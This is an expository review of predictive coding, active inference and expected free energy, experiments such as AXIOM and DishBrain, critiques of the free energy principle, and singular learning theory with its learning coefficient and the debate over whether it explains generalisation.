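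In early tests, the differences between predictive coding and backpropagation mostly favored backpropagation. Rosenbaum trained a five-layer network on MNIST with the unmodified predictive coding rule and got about the same accuracy as with backpropagation, but training took 31 seconds instead of 8. On a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, the unmodified rule failed, and the loss grew during training. Holding the predictions fixed solved this problem, but training took 848 seconds, or 300 seconds in the exact version, compared with 58 seconds for backpropagation.

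Depth remained an obstacle for predictive coding. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that the standard method did badly in deeper models, and that combining new inference and update methods closed the gap in a ten-layer network. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. The unmodified method is still weak. *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) reports 41.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a standard fully connected network, and 51.44% when the layers nearest the input and output settle first.

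The largest test so far is by Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet, which nobody had done with predictive coding before. The correct label was missing from the network's top five predictions for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for the same architecture trained by backpropagation. The comparison looks fair because they tuned the settings both methods share before tuning those specific to their own method.

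However, they used the gentle nudge from the table's last row, not the usual rule. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, nudging the outputs worked about as well as moving them directly towards the target. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, nudging did clearly better, but only when they replaced squared error at the output with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. So predictive coding nearly matched backpropagation at scale using a method designed to approximate backpropagation's gradients.

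Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, look for an advantage in how predictive coding differs from backpropagation. Their example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, with every weight equal to 1. Given an input of 1, it outputs (1, 1), but the target is (−1, 1), so only the first output needs to change. A small backpropagation step moves the outputs in the direction (−4, −2), so the unwanted change in the second output is 0.5 times the wanted change in the first. Predictive coding moves them in the direction (−10, −4), which reduces that ratio to 0.4. For linear networks, they prove that settling at equilibrium amounts to multiplying the output error by a matrix that partly cancels such unwanted changes.

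The advantage should be largest in deep, narrow or already trained networks. In their experiments, predictive coding did learn from fewer examples, mostly in small networks. A theory of learning needs distinctive predictions like this one. It may matter less for the brain, which Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz describe as much wider than deep, because they found that predictive coding turns into backpropagation in networks with that shape.

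Another way to test predictive coding is to compare a network's internal representations with brain activity. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, trained networks on video to predict their future input at every level, without letting errors pass between levels. They measured whether images that produced similar activity in the network also produced similar activity in seven visual regions of the human brain. Across 14 comparisons with two standard vision models, their main network matched brain activity significantly better in seven and significantly worse in none. It also easily beat PredNet, the best-known earlier network of this type, but this means little because PredNet did no better than an untrained version of the new architecture.

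Two variants with the same architecture that let errors pass between levels also did well, winning 16 of 28 comparisons and losing two. Two others subtracted the prediction from the input, as in the classic 1999 model, and won two of 28 comparisons and lost 21. Local learning can therefore produce brain-like representations, but the variants closest to the original theory did worst. The main network also replaced the squared errors in F with a contrastive loss, which rewards it for distinguishing the true future input from false ones.

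### Expected free energy

Predictive coding explains perception and learning, but an agent also has to act. A plan can't lower the free energy of observations that have not happened yet, so active inference scores each plan π by its *expected free energy*:

G(π) = E[ln *q*(*s* | π) − ln *p̃*(*o*, *s*)].

Here *s* is a future state of the world, *o* is what the agent will observe, and E is the average over what the agent expects to happen under the plan. The distribution *p̃* represents the agent's goals by giving high probability to the observations it prefers. If the agent's inference is accurate, G splits into two terms:

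G(π) ≈ −E[ln *p̃*(*o*)] − E[D(*q*(*s* | *o*) ‖ *q*(*s* | π))].

The goal term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The information-seeking term subtracts the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to change, so a plan scores better if the agent expects to learn more from it.

Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes, and its preferences give food a probability of 0.7 and an empty box 0.3. The first box certainly contains food, so opening it provides no information and scores −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The second is equally likely to contain food or nothing. Its goal term is −½ ln 0.7 − ½ ln 0.3 = 0.780, but opening it provides ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information, which reduces the score to 0.087. The agent chooses the lower score, so it opens the second box for the information. Proponents see it as a major strength that one formula balances exploration against reward, since reinforcement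 learning, the standard approach to training agents by reward, often adds a separate bonus for exploring.

The usual argument for this formula is that an agent that must minimise free energy should expect to do so in future, and will therefore choose plans with low expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. Variational free energy measures how far the agent's *posterior* is from its model, and it is an upper bound on surprisal. The most natural extension to the future keeps both properties:

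G′(π) = E[ln *q*(*s* | *o*) − ln *p̃*(*o*, *s*)].

G′ differs from G only in replacing *q*(*s* | π), what the agent believes before observing, with *q*(*s* | *o*), what it will believe afterward. This removes the reward for exploring. G′ equals G plus the expected information gain, so the second box scores 0.087 + 0.693 = 0.780, and the agent now opens the first. Millidge and colleagues go further and say that G′ actively discourages exploration, but that depends on how one writes the preferences. If they concern only observations, as in this example, the information terms cancel and the agent is indifferent to learning.

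The original formula also loses the connection with surprisal. Information gain is never negative, so with accurate inference G is a *lower* bound on the expected surprisal, and lowering G can move it further from the quantity that the principle says organisms minimise. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the formula contains curiosity because its designers chose to include it. They do not object to using the formula, but they propose a replacement that measures the divergence between the future an agent expects and the one it wants. The replacement has the same information-seeking term and becomes the ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known.

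Proponents have other derivations. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) says that expected free energy inherits its form from a newer version of the principle, which describes whole paths through time instead of a steady state. Millidge and colleagues allowed that their conclusions might look different in continuous time. But the gap between expected and variational free energy matters for any derivation. As *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) points out, until someone establishes a link between them, nobody can claim that an agent minimising its expected free energy also minimises its variational free energy.

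### Agents that play games

In a 2021 thesis, Millidge compared an active-inference agent that used neural networks with simple reinforcement-learning methods on three standard control tasks. The agent outperformed them on two, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm. On the third, landing a spacecraft, a basic policy-gradient method easily beat the agent. Each result was an average of only five runs, and the baselines were far weaker than the best methods available at the time.

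*AXIOM* (2025), from the company VERSES, made a more ambitious comparison, testing its agent against BBF and DreamerV3, two reinforcement-learning systems known for learning from little data. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten simple games. AXIOM has no neural network. It divides the screen into objects, learns a small set of simple motions for them, adds new components when the existing ones can't explain what happens, and regularly merges redundant ones. To choose actions, it simulates possible futures and picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs and includes two versions of AXIOM that each lack one part.

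| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
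| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |

AXIOM had the best average of the three systems in six games, tied for best in two, and did worse than both other systems in the games Cross and Drive. The paper, however, describes it as matching or beating the others in every game. Some of its wins were large, and it used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

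However, VERSES also designed the games, and they suit AXIOM. Their objects are single-coloured, move smoothly and rarely interact, as AXIOM is built to assume. BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn from the pixels that there were objects. In games where they seemed to do no better than chance after 10,000 steps, they improved with more training. No one has yet shown that AXIOM can play games designed without its assumptions in mind.

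The last two columns help separate the effect of active inference from that of the rest of the design. Without the information-seeking term, AXIOM scored higher in eight games out of ten. Many of these differences are within the variation between runs, but they give no sign that the term explains AXIOM's success. *AXIOM* suggests that it sometimes led the agent into situations that were informative but bad for its score. Merging components mattered much more in some games. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. The results are good evidence that built-in knowledge about objects lets an agent learn from less data, but a researcher could accept that without accepting the free energy principle.

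### Neurons in a dish

A test on living neurons avoids the objection that engineers built the desired result into the system. In 2022, Brett Kagan of the company Cortical Labs and colleagues, including Friston, described a system called DishBrain in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. They grew cortical cells from embryonic rodents or human stem cells on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Each culture had about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a discussion of the project's ethics. Electrical pulses to one region signalled where the ball was, and activity in other regions moved the paddle.

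The experiment tested the principle through the feedback it gave the culture. When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a short, predictable burst of stimulation. When it missed, the culture received several seconds of unpredictable stimulation. If neurons act to make their input more predictable, the culture should learn to hit the ball even without a reward in the ordinary sense. The controls included electrode arrays without neurons and cultures that moved the paddle without information about the ball. Other experiments replaced the unpredictable stimulation with silence or gave no feedback at all.

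Kagan and colleagues reported apparent learning within five minutes, but not in the controls, and found that structured feedback was important for this learning. The effect was small. Rallies averaged about one hit and were only slightly longer after the first five minutes than during them.

Much of the public dispute concerned the word "sentience". Kagan and colleagues used it to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require any experience. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and many other neuroscientists objected in *Neuron* that the results justified neither this word nor "intelligence". The dispute about the mechanism matters more for the free energy principle. Irregular stimulation might disrupt only the connections that were active before a miss, which would improve play without any inference. Shahaf and Marom had also trained cultured neurons without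 using the principle in 2001, by switching off the stimulation whenever the neurons gave a chosen response. The principle did suggest a form of feedback that seems to work, but the experiment didn't compare the principle's prediction with that of a specific rival theory of plasticity.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning. The comparison can show how quickly neurons learn, but not whether they learn by minimising free energy, because the reinforcement-learning programs are not models of neurons.

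Takuya Isomura, Friston and two colleagues came closer to a quantitative test in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023). They stimulated cultures of rat cortical neurons with patterns made by mixing two hidden signals. Over many sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other, as if the network were inferring the causes of its input. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted this specialization in the way that altered prior beliefs would. Most importantly, they fitted a model to early recordings and used it to predict later changes in the connections.

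That prediction could have failed, so it is better evidence than a free energy calculated after the fact. However, Isomura and colleagues had already shown that, for a broad class of networks, one can rewrite the equations for activity and plasticity as inference under some model of the world. If the cultures belong to that class, the equations give the same prediction whether or not one calls the connection strengths beliefs. The experiment is therefore evidence that a particular model of neurons and synapses describes these cultures well, and the Bayesian reading adds an interpretation of that model's equations.

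### Unification in name

Predictive processing is a family of theories that treat perception, action and thought as ways to reduce prediction error. In *Unification by Fiat* (2020), Piotr Litwin and Marcin Miłkowski argue that its many models share little beyond their vocabulary and don't apply one set of principles. They say that key terms change meaning from model to model, some models contradict the official theory, and researchers seldom test them against data. On this view, a growing number of models is not a sign of progress towards a unified theory.

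The work on predictive coding and active inference partly supports this. "Prediction error" is a sum of squares in Rosenbaum's networks and a contrastive loss in those of Gütlin and colleagues. Rosenbaum also found that large errors inside a network do not necessarily correspond to surprising features of its input, although the word "surprise" suggests they should. Perception minimises variational free energy, and planning minimises expected free energy. If Millidge and colleagues are right, these are separate quantities with similar names. Their proposed replacement would be an improvement because one quantity would cover both perception and planning.

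*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint, is much harsher. It calls the principle unscientific, describes active inference as repackaged feedback control, and says that the principle has not produced "a single novel, testable, and non-retrofit prediction" about brains or behaviour. It argues that neuroscientists should retire the principle as a scientific framework. The claim about predictions is hard to accept without qualification, because Isomura and colleagues forecast changes in connections that had not yet been given to their model. A critic can still reply that the forecast came from the model of plasticity, but that objection is about whether the principle deserves the credit, not whether there is testable work.

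Defenders of the principle answer, as they did to Byrnes, that it is a mathematical tool and a common language for building models. Two results give this some support. Millidge's work on the principle led to a simpler local learning rule that also approximates backpropagation, and AXIOM uses closely related calculations to recognise objects, learn how they move, and plan. But defenders who say this can't also count DishBrain or AXIOM as evidence that all brains minimise free energy.

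A single experiment could test whether the free energy principle unifies perception and action in more than words. Researchers could estimate a neuron culture's model of the world from its responses to stimulation, as Isomura and colleagues did, and then use that model, without refitting it, to predict how the same culture will move a paddle. Separate theories of perception and action would give no reason to expect the prediction to succeed.

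## Singular learning theory: the theorem and the claim about generalisation

Singular learning theory also centres on a free energy, but a Bayesian one rather than a variational one. It concerns a network's weights and training examples, so nobody has to decide where the system ends or which of its states encode beliefs. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory in Japan over about twenty years, with students and collaborators. Watanabe's main theorem describes how the Bayesian free energy grows with the number of examples.

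### Redundant parameters

Classical statistics usually assumes that a model is *regular*, meaning that different parameter settings give different predictions and any small change in the parameters changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. A model that breaks either condition is *singular*, and neural networks break both. A simple example is a network with one input *x*, one hidden unit that passes on its weighted sum unchanged, and two weights *u* and *v*, so its output is *uvx*. The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6*x*, as do infinitely many other pairs.

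In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview from May 2024, Murfet, a mathematician, says that this kind of redundancy matters because it varies between settings of the weights, and that it would be a boring technicality if it were the same everywhere. Where *uv* = 6, keeping the output fixed requires raising one weight while lowering the other. Where both weights are zero, either can change alone without affecting the output, though not both at once.

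This redundancy invalidates the usual penalty for complexity. In a regular model with *d* parameters, the Bayesian free energy after *n* examples is about

F ≈ *n*L + (*d*/2) ln *n*,

where L is the average loss at the best setting. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, derives the second term from a volume. As data accumulate, the posterior shrinks to a ball around the best setting, with a radius of about 1/√*n*. The prior gave that ball a probability of about *n*^(−*d*/2), and the negative log of this is (*d*/2) ln *n*. Each parameter therefore costs ½ ln *n*, or 4.6 nats at 10,000 examples. Statisticians use this formula, known as the Bayesian information criterion, to choose between models.

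In a singular model the posterior stays spread out along the directions in which the predictions do not change, rather than shrinking to a ball. It therefore keeps more of the prior's volume, and the true penalty is smaller. The derivation also divides by a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the best setting. That measure is zero in a flat direction, so the approximation fails.

### The learning coefficient

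Watanabe replaced the count of parameters with a measure of how quickly volume shrinks. Let K(*w*) be the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's distribution at setting *w*, so that K is zero at a perfect setting. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior for which K(*w*) is at most ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(*m*−1),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and the whole number *m* is its multiplicity. A small λ means that nearly perfect settings are still plentiful when one demands a very good fit.

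The table works this out for four models with two weights, each drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1.

| K | Perfect settings | λ | *m* | Share with K ≤ 0.01 | Share with K ≤ 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | one point | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
| (*u* + *v*)² | a line | 1/2 | 1 | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| *u*⁴ | a line | 1/4 | 1 | 32% | 10% |
| *u*²*v*² | two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 | 33% | 5.6% |

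The first model is regular. Its good settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, which equals *d*/2. The second model depends only on the sum of its weights, so its good settings form a strip along the line *u* = −*v*. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter.

The perfect settings for *u*⁴ also form a line, but the loss rises so slowly beside it that the strip's width is proportional to ε^(1/4). So λ depends on how flat the loss is around the perfect settings as well as on how many there are. The last row gives the loss of the small network *uvx* when the correct output is always zero, apart from a constant factor that does not affect λ. Its good settings satisfy |*uv*| ≤ √ε and have an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ ln 1/ε). The logarithm, which makes *m* equal to 2, comes from the crossing at (0, 0), where the strips along the two axes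 widen and merge.

Real models have more complicated losses, but a theorem from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities guarantees that, near any perfect setting, new coordinates exist in which K is a product of powers *u*₁^*k*₁ *u*₂^*k*₂ …, times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates stretches volume by a similar product, with powers *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the rule that λ is the smallest value of (*h* + 1)/*k*, and *m* is the number of coordinates that reach it. For *u*²*v*², both coordinates have *k* = 2 and *h* = 0, so λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2. For *u*² + *v*², polar coordinates turn K into *r*² and stretch area by *r*, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

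*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates the known result that analytic changes of coordinates do not change λ. Halving one weight and doubling the next therefore leaves λ the same, but it did change the binned information that researchers used to test the information bottleneck.

### Watanabe's theorem

The theorem states that the Bayesian free energy after *n* examples is

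F = *n*L + λ ln *n* − (*m* − 1) ln ln *n* + a remainder that stays bounded as *n* grows.

The volume law makes this plausible. Settings with K below about 1/*n* fit *n* examples almost as well as a perfect setting, so they dominate the average over the prior. Substituting ε = 1/*n* into the law and taking the negative log gives both penalty terms.

The same coefficient also gives the leading term of the prediction error. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and a Bayesian learner averages its predictions over the whole posterior, the expected KL divergence between the true distribution and those predictions is λ/*n*, plus terms that shrink faster.

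*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) lists the theorem's conditions in full. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The parameters must lie in a bounded region, with a smooth, positive prior. The log probabilities must be analytic in the parameters, which means a power series describes them exactly around every point. A technical condition also limits how much the log probabilities vary from example to example near the best parameter settings. Finally, *n* goes to infinity while the number of parameters stays fixed.

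The penalty can be much smaller than the usual one. One example is a network with one input, 100 tanh units, one output and 200 weights, whose correct output is always zero. The standard formula gives a penalty of 100 ln *n*. Kurumadani explains the correct calculation as a shopping problem, in which 2λ is the largest number of items that 100 units of money can buy. The items are priced at 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are the powers of *x* in the series for tanh. The ten cheapest cost 100 in total, so λ is 5. After 10,000 examples, the expected error is about 0.0005 nats, compared with 0.01 for a regular model with 200 parameters.

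Kurumadani's formula gives only an upper bound on λ in general, but with one input it agrees with values that others had calculated exactly. Mathematicians also know λ for networks whose units are all linear. They know little about λ for deep networks with nonlinear units, so researchers have to estimate it by sampling parameter settings near a trained solution.

### A phase transition

A loss landscape can contain several kinds of solution, and the theorem can be applied to each region separately. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives the approximate result that the free energy of the whole model is the lowest regional value of *n*L + λ ln *n*, and that the posterior concentrates in the region with that value. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 20.

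| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,084.2 |
| 14,400 | 1,487.9 | 1,487.5 |
| 20,000 | 2,049.5 | 1,998.1 |

B fits better by 0.01 per example, but its penalty is larger by 15 ln *n*, so the posterior favours B only after about 14,400 examples. The change is abrupt because a difference in free energy is the logarithm of the odds. A thousand examples before the crossover, the odds are about 7,500 to 1 for A. A thousand examples after it, they are about 8,000 to 1 for B. In a regular model, the posterior would narrow around one setting.

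Murfet says in the interview that the theorem makes such jumps likely but does not guarantee them, because its unspecified terms could hide them. Researchers therefore had to look for the jumps in experiments.

### Low λ and simple functions

These results seem to solve the generalisation puzzle. Among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior comes to give the most weight to those with the lowest λ, and a low λ means a low expected error. One introduction to the theory equated complex singularities with fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation. Another was titled "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor".

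Skalse attacked the step from low λ to simple functions. The example in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, from November 2023, is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃*x* + θ₄θ₅θ₆*x*² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀*x*³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅*x*⁴.

The constant function 1 and *x*⁴ both fit the only data point, *x* = 1, *y* = 1. Most people would guess the constant. Skalse argued that *x*⁴ has the lower λ, because the parameters can change in more directions without altering the function. A Bayesian learner would then favour the more complicated function, even though the model meets the theory's assumptions.

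This particular example does not work. Murfet doubted the ordering in an earlier version, and the final version has a similar problem. Since θ₁ stands alone, changing it always changes the output at *x* = 1. The loss therefore looks like (*u* + *v*)² around every perfect fit, and λ is 1/2 for all of them.

The general point is correct, however, and a smaller model demonstrates it:

*f*(*x*) = *a*³ + (1 − *b*³)*x*⁴.

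At *x* = 1 this gives the right answer whenever *a* = *b*. Setting both to 1 gives the constant function, with λ = 1/2. Setting both to 0 gives *x*⁴, with λ = 1/3, because the loss (*a*³ − *b*³)² is much flatter there. As noisy examples at *x* = 1 accumulate, the posterior concentrates on *x*⁴.

Nobody in the exchange thought networks behave like this. Liam Carroll, who wrote the introduction about Occam's razor, called the polynomial "quite pathological", and Skalse agreed. Both expected low λ to go with simplicity in actual networks, but Skalse argued that the theorem does not imply this.

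Skalse prefers to make the assumption directly. If most of a network's parameter settings compute simple functions, and SGD roughly samples from the settings that fit the data, then training will usually find a simple function, and explaining why doesn't require algebraic geometry. *My impression of singular learning theory* gives a similar argument based on counting how many settings on a fine grid compute each function.

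A commenter on that post pointed out that the full theory also distinguishes settings that compute the same function. In the network *uvx*, the settings (*u*, *v*) = (0, 0) and (0, 1) both always output zero, but (0, 0) has more nearly perfect settings around it. The post's author asked why this should matter if the function is the same. The commenter suggested that training usually stops before it reaches a perfect setting, so it helps to know which one it is approaching. This is reasonable, but it assumes that SGD follows the posterior.

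### Murfet's answer

The learning coefficient λ measures how much more information it takes, within a particular model, to refine a setting that is already almost right. Murfet replied to Skalse that λ was never meant to measure the simplicity of a function in itself, as Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes something) does. One can build a model in which refinement takes little information near a complicated function and a lot near a simple one. Murfet then separated two questions that people conflate when they discuss the generalisation puzzle.

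The first question is how a model with far too many parameters can generalise, when the Bayesian information criterion penalises every parameter. Murfet thinks that the theory comes close to answering this. The remaining steps are to show that the limit of infinite data is appropriate in practice, that the Bayesian error corresponds to the test error of a network trained by SGD, and that the technical conditions hold. Skalse granted the point but did not find the question very mysterious, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable model.

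The second question is why neural networks in particular do well on natural data, and Murfet said that the theory is far from answering it. An answer has to use some fact about networks that does not hold for singular models in general. In 2023 the theory had few such facts: values of λ for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and a forthcoming proof by Miki Aoyagi that λ stays bounded in linear networks however deep they are. Nobody could say what distinguishes networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and that Murfet had put it better.

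Murfet still thought that the theory makes the second question more tractable. If one draws a single setting from the posterior, its expected loss on new data is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/*n*,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach. The *singular fluctuation* ν reflects how much the fit varies across the posterior, and *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) relates it to the way free energy responds to a change in temperature. The question then becomes why L₀, λ and ν are all low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse accepted this as a real reduction but expected more progress from studying which functions a network's parameters produce.

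They also agreed that the introductory posts could mislead readers. Murfet defended the posts' technical content, but had met people in Berkeley and elsewhere who believed that the theory had resolved the second question. To the extent that the posts misled readers, Murfet wrote, they did "a disservice to the ongoing scientific work". Carroll answered that a striking title was justified because almost nobody had heard of the theory at the time, and that the text claimed only that singular models have "the capacity to generalise well". Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that such posts could open with a table of what people want from a theory and what this one currently provides. Murfet now thought the theory was mainly valuable for explaining phase transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse thought it could help explain them.

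Murfet later returned to the relation between the two kinds of complexity. Troiani and Murfet study the Solomonoff distribution, which gives a string of data a high probability if short programs can produce it. They construct a single program that imitates Bayesian learning in a given model. It follows that the ideal code for *n* examples has a length of at most

*n*L + λ ln *n* − (*m* − 1) ln ln *n* + a bounded term,

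which is Watanabe's expansion again. A model with a low λ therefore provides a short description of its data. But this is only an upper bound, so data with a short description need not have a low λ in any particular model. The result also holds for every computable model that meets the conditions, whether or not it is a neural network. It connects λ to data compression without answering Murfet's second question.

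### How much data is enough

Murfet's first reservation concerned infinite data. The theorem guarantees that its remainder stays bounded as *n* grows, but not that it is small. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that this gives no explicit control at any finite sample size and develops a version of the theory that does.

The remainder includes a constant that depends on how much prior probability each region has. Murfet says in the interview that this constant was significant in experiments on a small network. In the example of A and B, a difference of 10 nats in A's favour would delay the crossover from about 14,400 examples to about 15,500. In a network with a million weights, a difference of a thousandth of a nat per weight would add up to 1,000 nats and delay the crossover to about 117,500 examples.

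Dmitry Vaintrob makes a broader version of this argument in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that realistic networks ever have enough data for it to apply. Because these networks have so many parameters, the error in Watanabe's approximation could be exponentially large at a finite sample size, and in the worst case the number of examples needed would also be exponential. Vaintrob admits that worst cases are often misleading and that approximations in physics often work well before anyone can prove they should.

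Another problem is that the theorem requires the singularity to be exact. Suppose the loss is *u*⁴ + 0.0001*u*² instead of *u*⁴. For values of K well above 10⁻⁸, the first term dominates and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. For much smaller values, the second term dominates and λ is 1/2. The theorem gives 1/2, but that value applies only beyond roughly 100 million examples. With fewer examples, 1/4 describes the model much better, even though the theorem does not justify using it. Networks rarely implement an ideal solution exactly, so Vaintrob expects such imperfections to be common.

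Vaintrob gives two cases in which the theory's predictions fail. One is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division. Experiments on this task confirmed the predictions of a different approximation, mean field theory, which treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a shared distribution. In mean field theory, the main part of the free energy does not come from the region around any singularity. The coefficient also need not be rational, whereas λ always is.

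The other case is approximating a weight matrix by the product of two smaller ones. The matrix's singular values measure its strength in different directions. Singular learning theory makes a distinctive prediction here if some of these values are exactly zero and the others are clearly larger. In trained networks, they tend to decline gradually instead. According to Vaintrob, treating the small values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. This case is weaker evidence than the first because the post only sketches the calculation and the model is linear.

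Measurements of quantities such as λ in networks are useful, and Vaintrob does not want researchers to stop making them. But Vaintrob regards them as results in the statistical physics of learning, and does not think they show that singularities explain what the networks do.

*From SLT to AIT* tries to avoid the limit by deriving an error bound for Bayesian learners that holds for any amount of data and does not require the examples to come from one fixed distribution. Suppose some setting of a network predicts well, and one millionth of the prior's volume agrees with it to within 0.001 nats on every possible input. Together, these settings have a weight of one millionth in the learner's average. After 10,000 examples, the learner's total loss can therefore exceed that of the good setting by at most 10,000 × 0.001 + ln 1,000,000 = 23.8 nats, or 0.0024 per example.

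The drawback is that the new volume requires a close match on every possible input. Watanabe's requires one only on average over the training distribution, so the new volume may be far smaller, and the post leaves open how to measure it in a real network. The bound also applies to polynomials. For a network to learn as well as an ideal learner that favours short programs, its parameters would have to encode such programs efficiently. Whether they do is again Skalse's question about which functions a model's parameters favour. According to the post, this condition probably fails for many architectures, but the post does not identify which ones satisfy it.

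### Smooth losses and gradient descent

Many networks use ReLU units, which have a sharp corner at zero, so their loss is not analytic. A ReLU unit that is off for every input stays off when its weights change slightly, so entire regions can have zero loss. For a loss such as max(0, *u*)², half of all settings have zero loss, so the volume of settings below a loss threshold does not shrink to zero as the threshold does, and no positive λ satisfies the volume law.

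Skalse thinks that replacing ReLU with an almost identical smooth function usually solves the problem, but not in the limit of infinite data, where the posterior depends on the finest details of the loss. Where two valleys cross, smoothing can create a flat area that traps a random walk that would have wandered away under the original loss. *My impression of singular learning theory* adds that analytic functions are rigid, because their values in one small region determine them everywhere. An analytic function can therefore match a network's loss very closely and still have different singularities.

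This obstacle is smaller than it sounds, because Aoyagi has derived λ directly for some ReLU networks, and Levine notes that modern language models often use smooth activation functions.

Treating SGD as Bayesian sampling is harder to justify. A posterior weighs all settings at once, while SGD follows one path from one starting point. The *n* in the theorem is the number of examples, but training is measured in steps and may use each example many times. Skalse considers this a minor problem, arguing that SGD behaves much like random sampling from the settings that fit. But the guess-and-check experiments that tested this idea gave conflicting results. A commenter on Skalse's post noted that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers when a general solution is available, and argued that explaining this requires distinguishing SGD from sampling.

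Carroll calls the Bayesian case "really quite closed" and the relation to SGD an open question. Murfet does not expect a proof soon, but thinks the posterior may well indicate which of two similar solutions training will reach when one is simpler and the other more accurate. In a small test network, SGD did reach the solution that the posterior favoured. Predictions are less safe when the solutions are far apart, because the outcome then depends on the entire training path.

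Levine suggests that mathematicians start with deep linear networks. When the initial weights are small, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and the loss falls in steps. Between drops, the network stays near a saddle, a point from which the loss can still fall in some directions. The usual definition of λ fails there because the volume of settings that do at least as well as the saddle does not shrink to zero. Levine asks mathematicians to find a definition that works at saddles, and then to prove or refute that λ rises each time the loss falls. If it does, gradient descent in these networks trades simplicity for accuracy in the same order as the posterior does when it moves from A to B.

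## Singular learning theory: the local learning coefficient in trained networks

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a trained language model, because the only general method requires resolving the singularities of its loss. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed using random sampling to estimate the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which is λ for the neighbourhood of one trained solution. Since then, much of the experimental work on singular learning theory has tracked this estimate through training.

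### How the estimator works

Suppose the loss rises as *u*² on either side of its minimum, and we draw values of *u* with probability proportional to e^(−τ*u*²). A larger τ keeps the draws closer to the minimum. The loss of a draw is on average 1/(2τ) above the minimum, so multiplying this average by τ gives 1/2 for any τ. If the loss rises as *u*⁴ instead, the result is 1/4. These are the values of λ for the two losses. For more complicated losses, the result approaches λ as τ grows.

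In a network, the user starts at the trained weights *w*\* and runs SGLD, a noisy version of SGD. Each step changes the weights by

Δ*w* = −(η/2)[τ ∇L(*w*) + γ(*w* − *w*\*)] + √η ξ.

The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss on a batch of examples, the second pulls them back towards *w*\*, and ξ is random noise. After many steps, the estimate is

τ × (average loss of the draws − loss at *w*\*).

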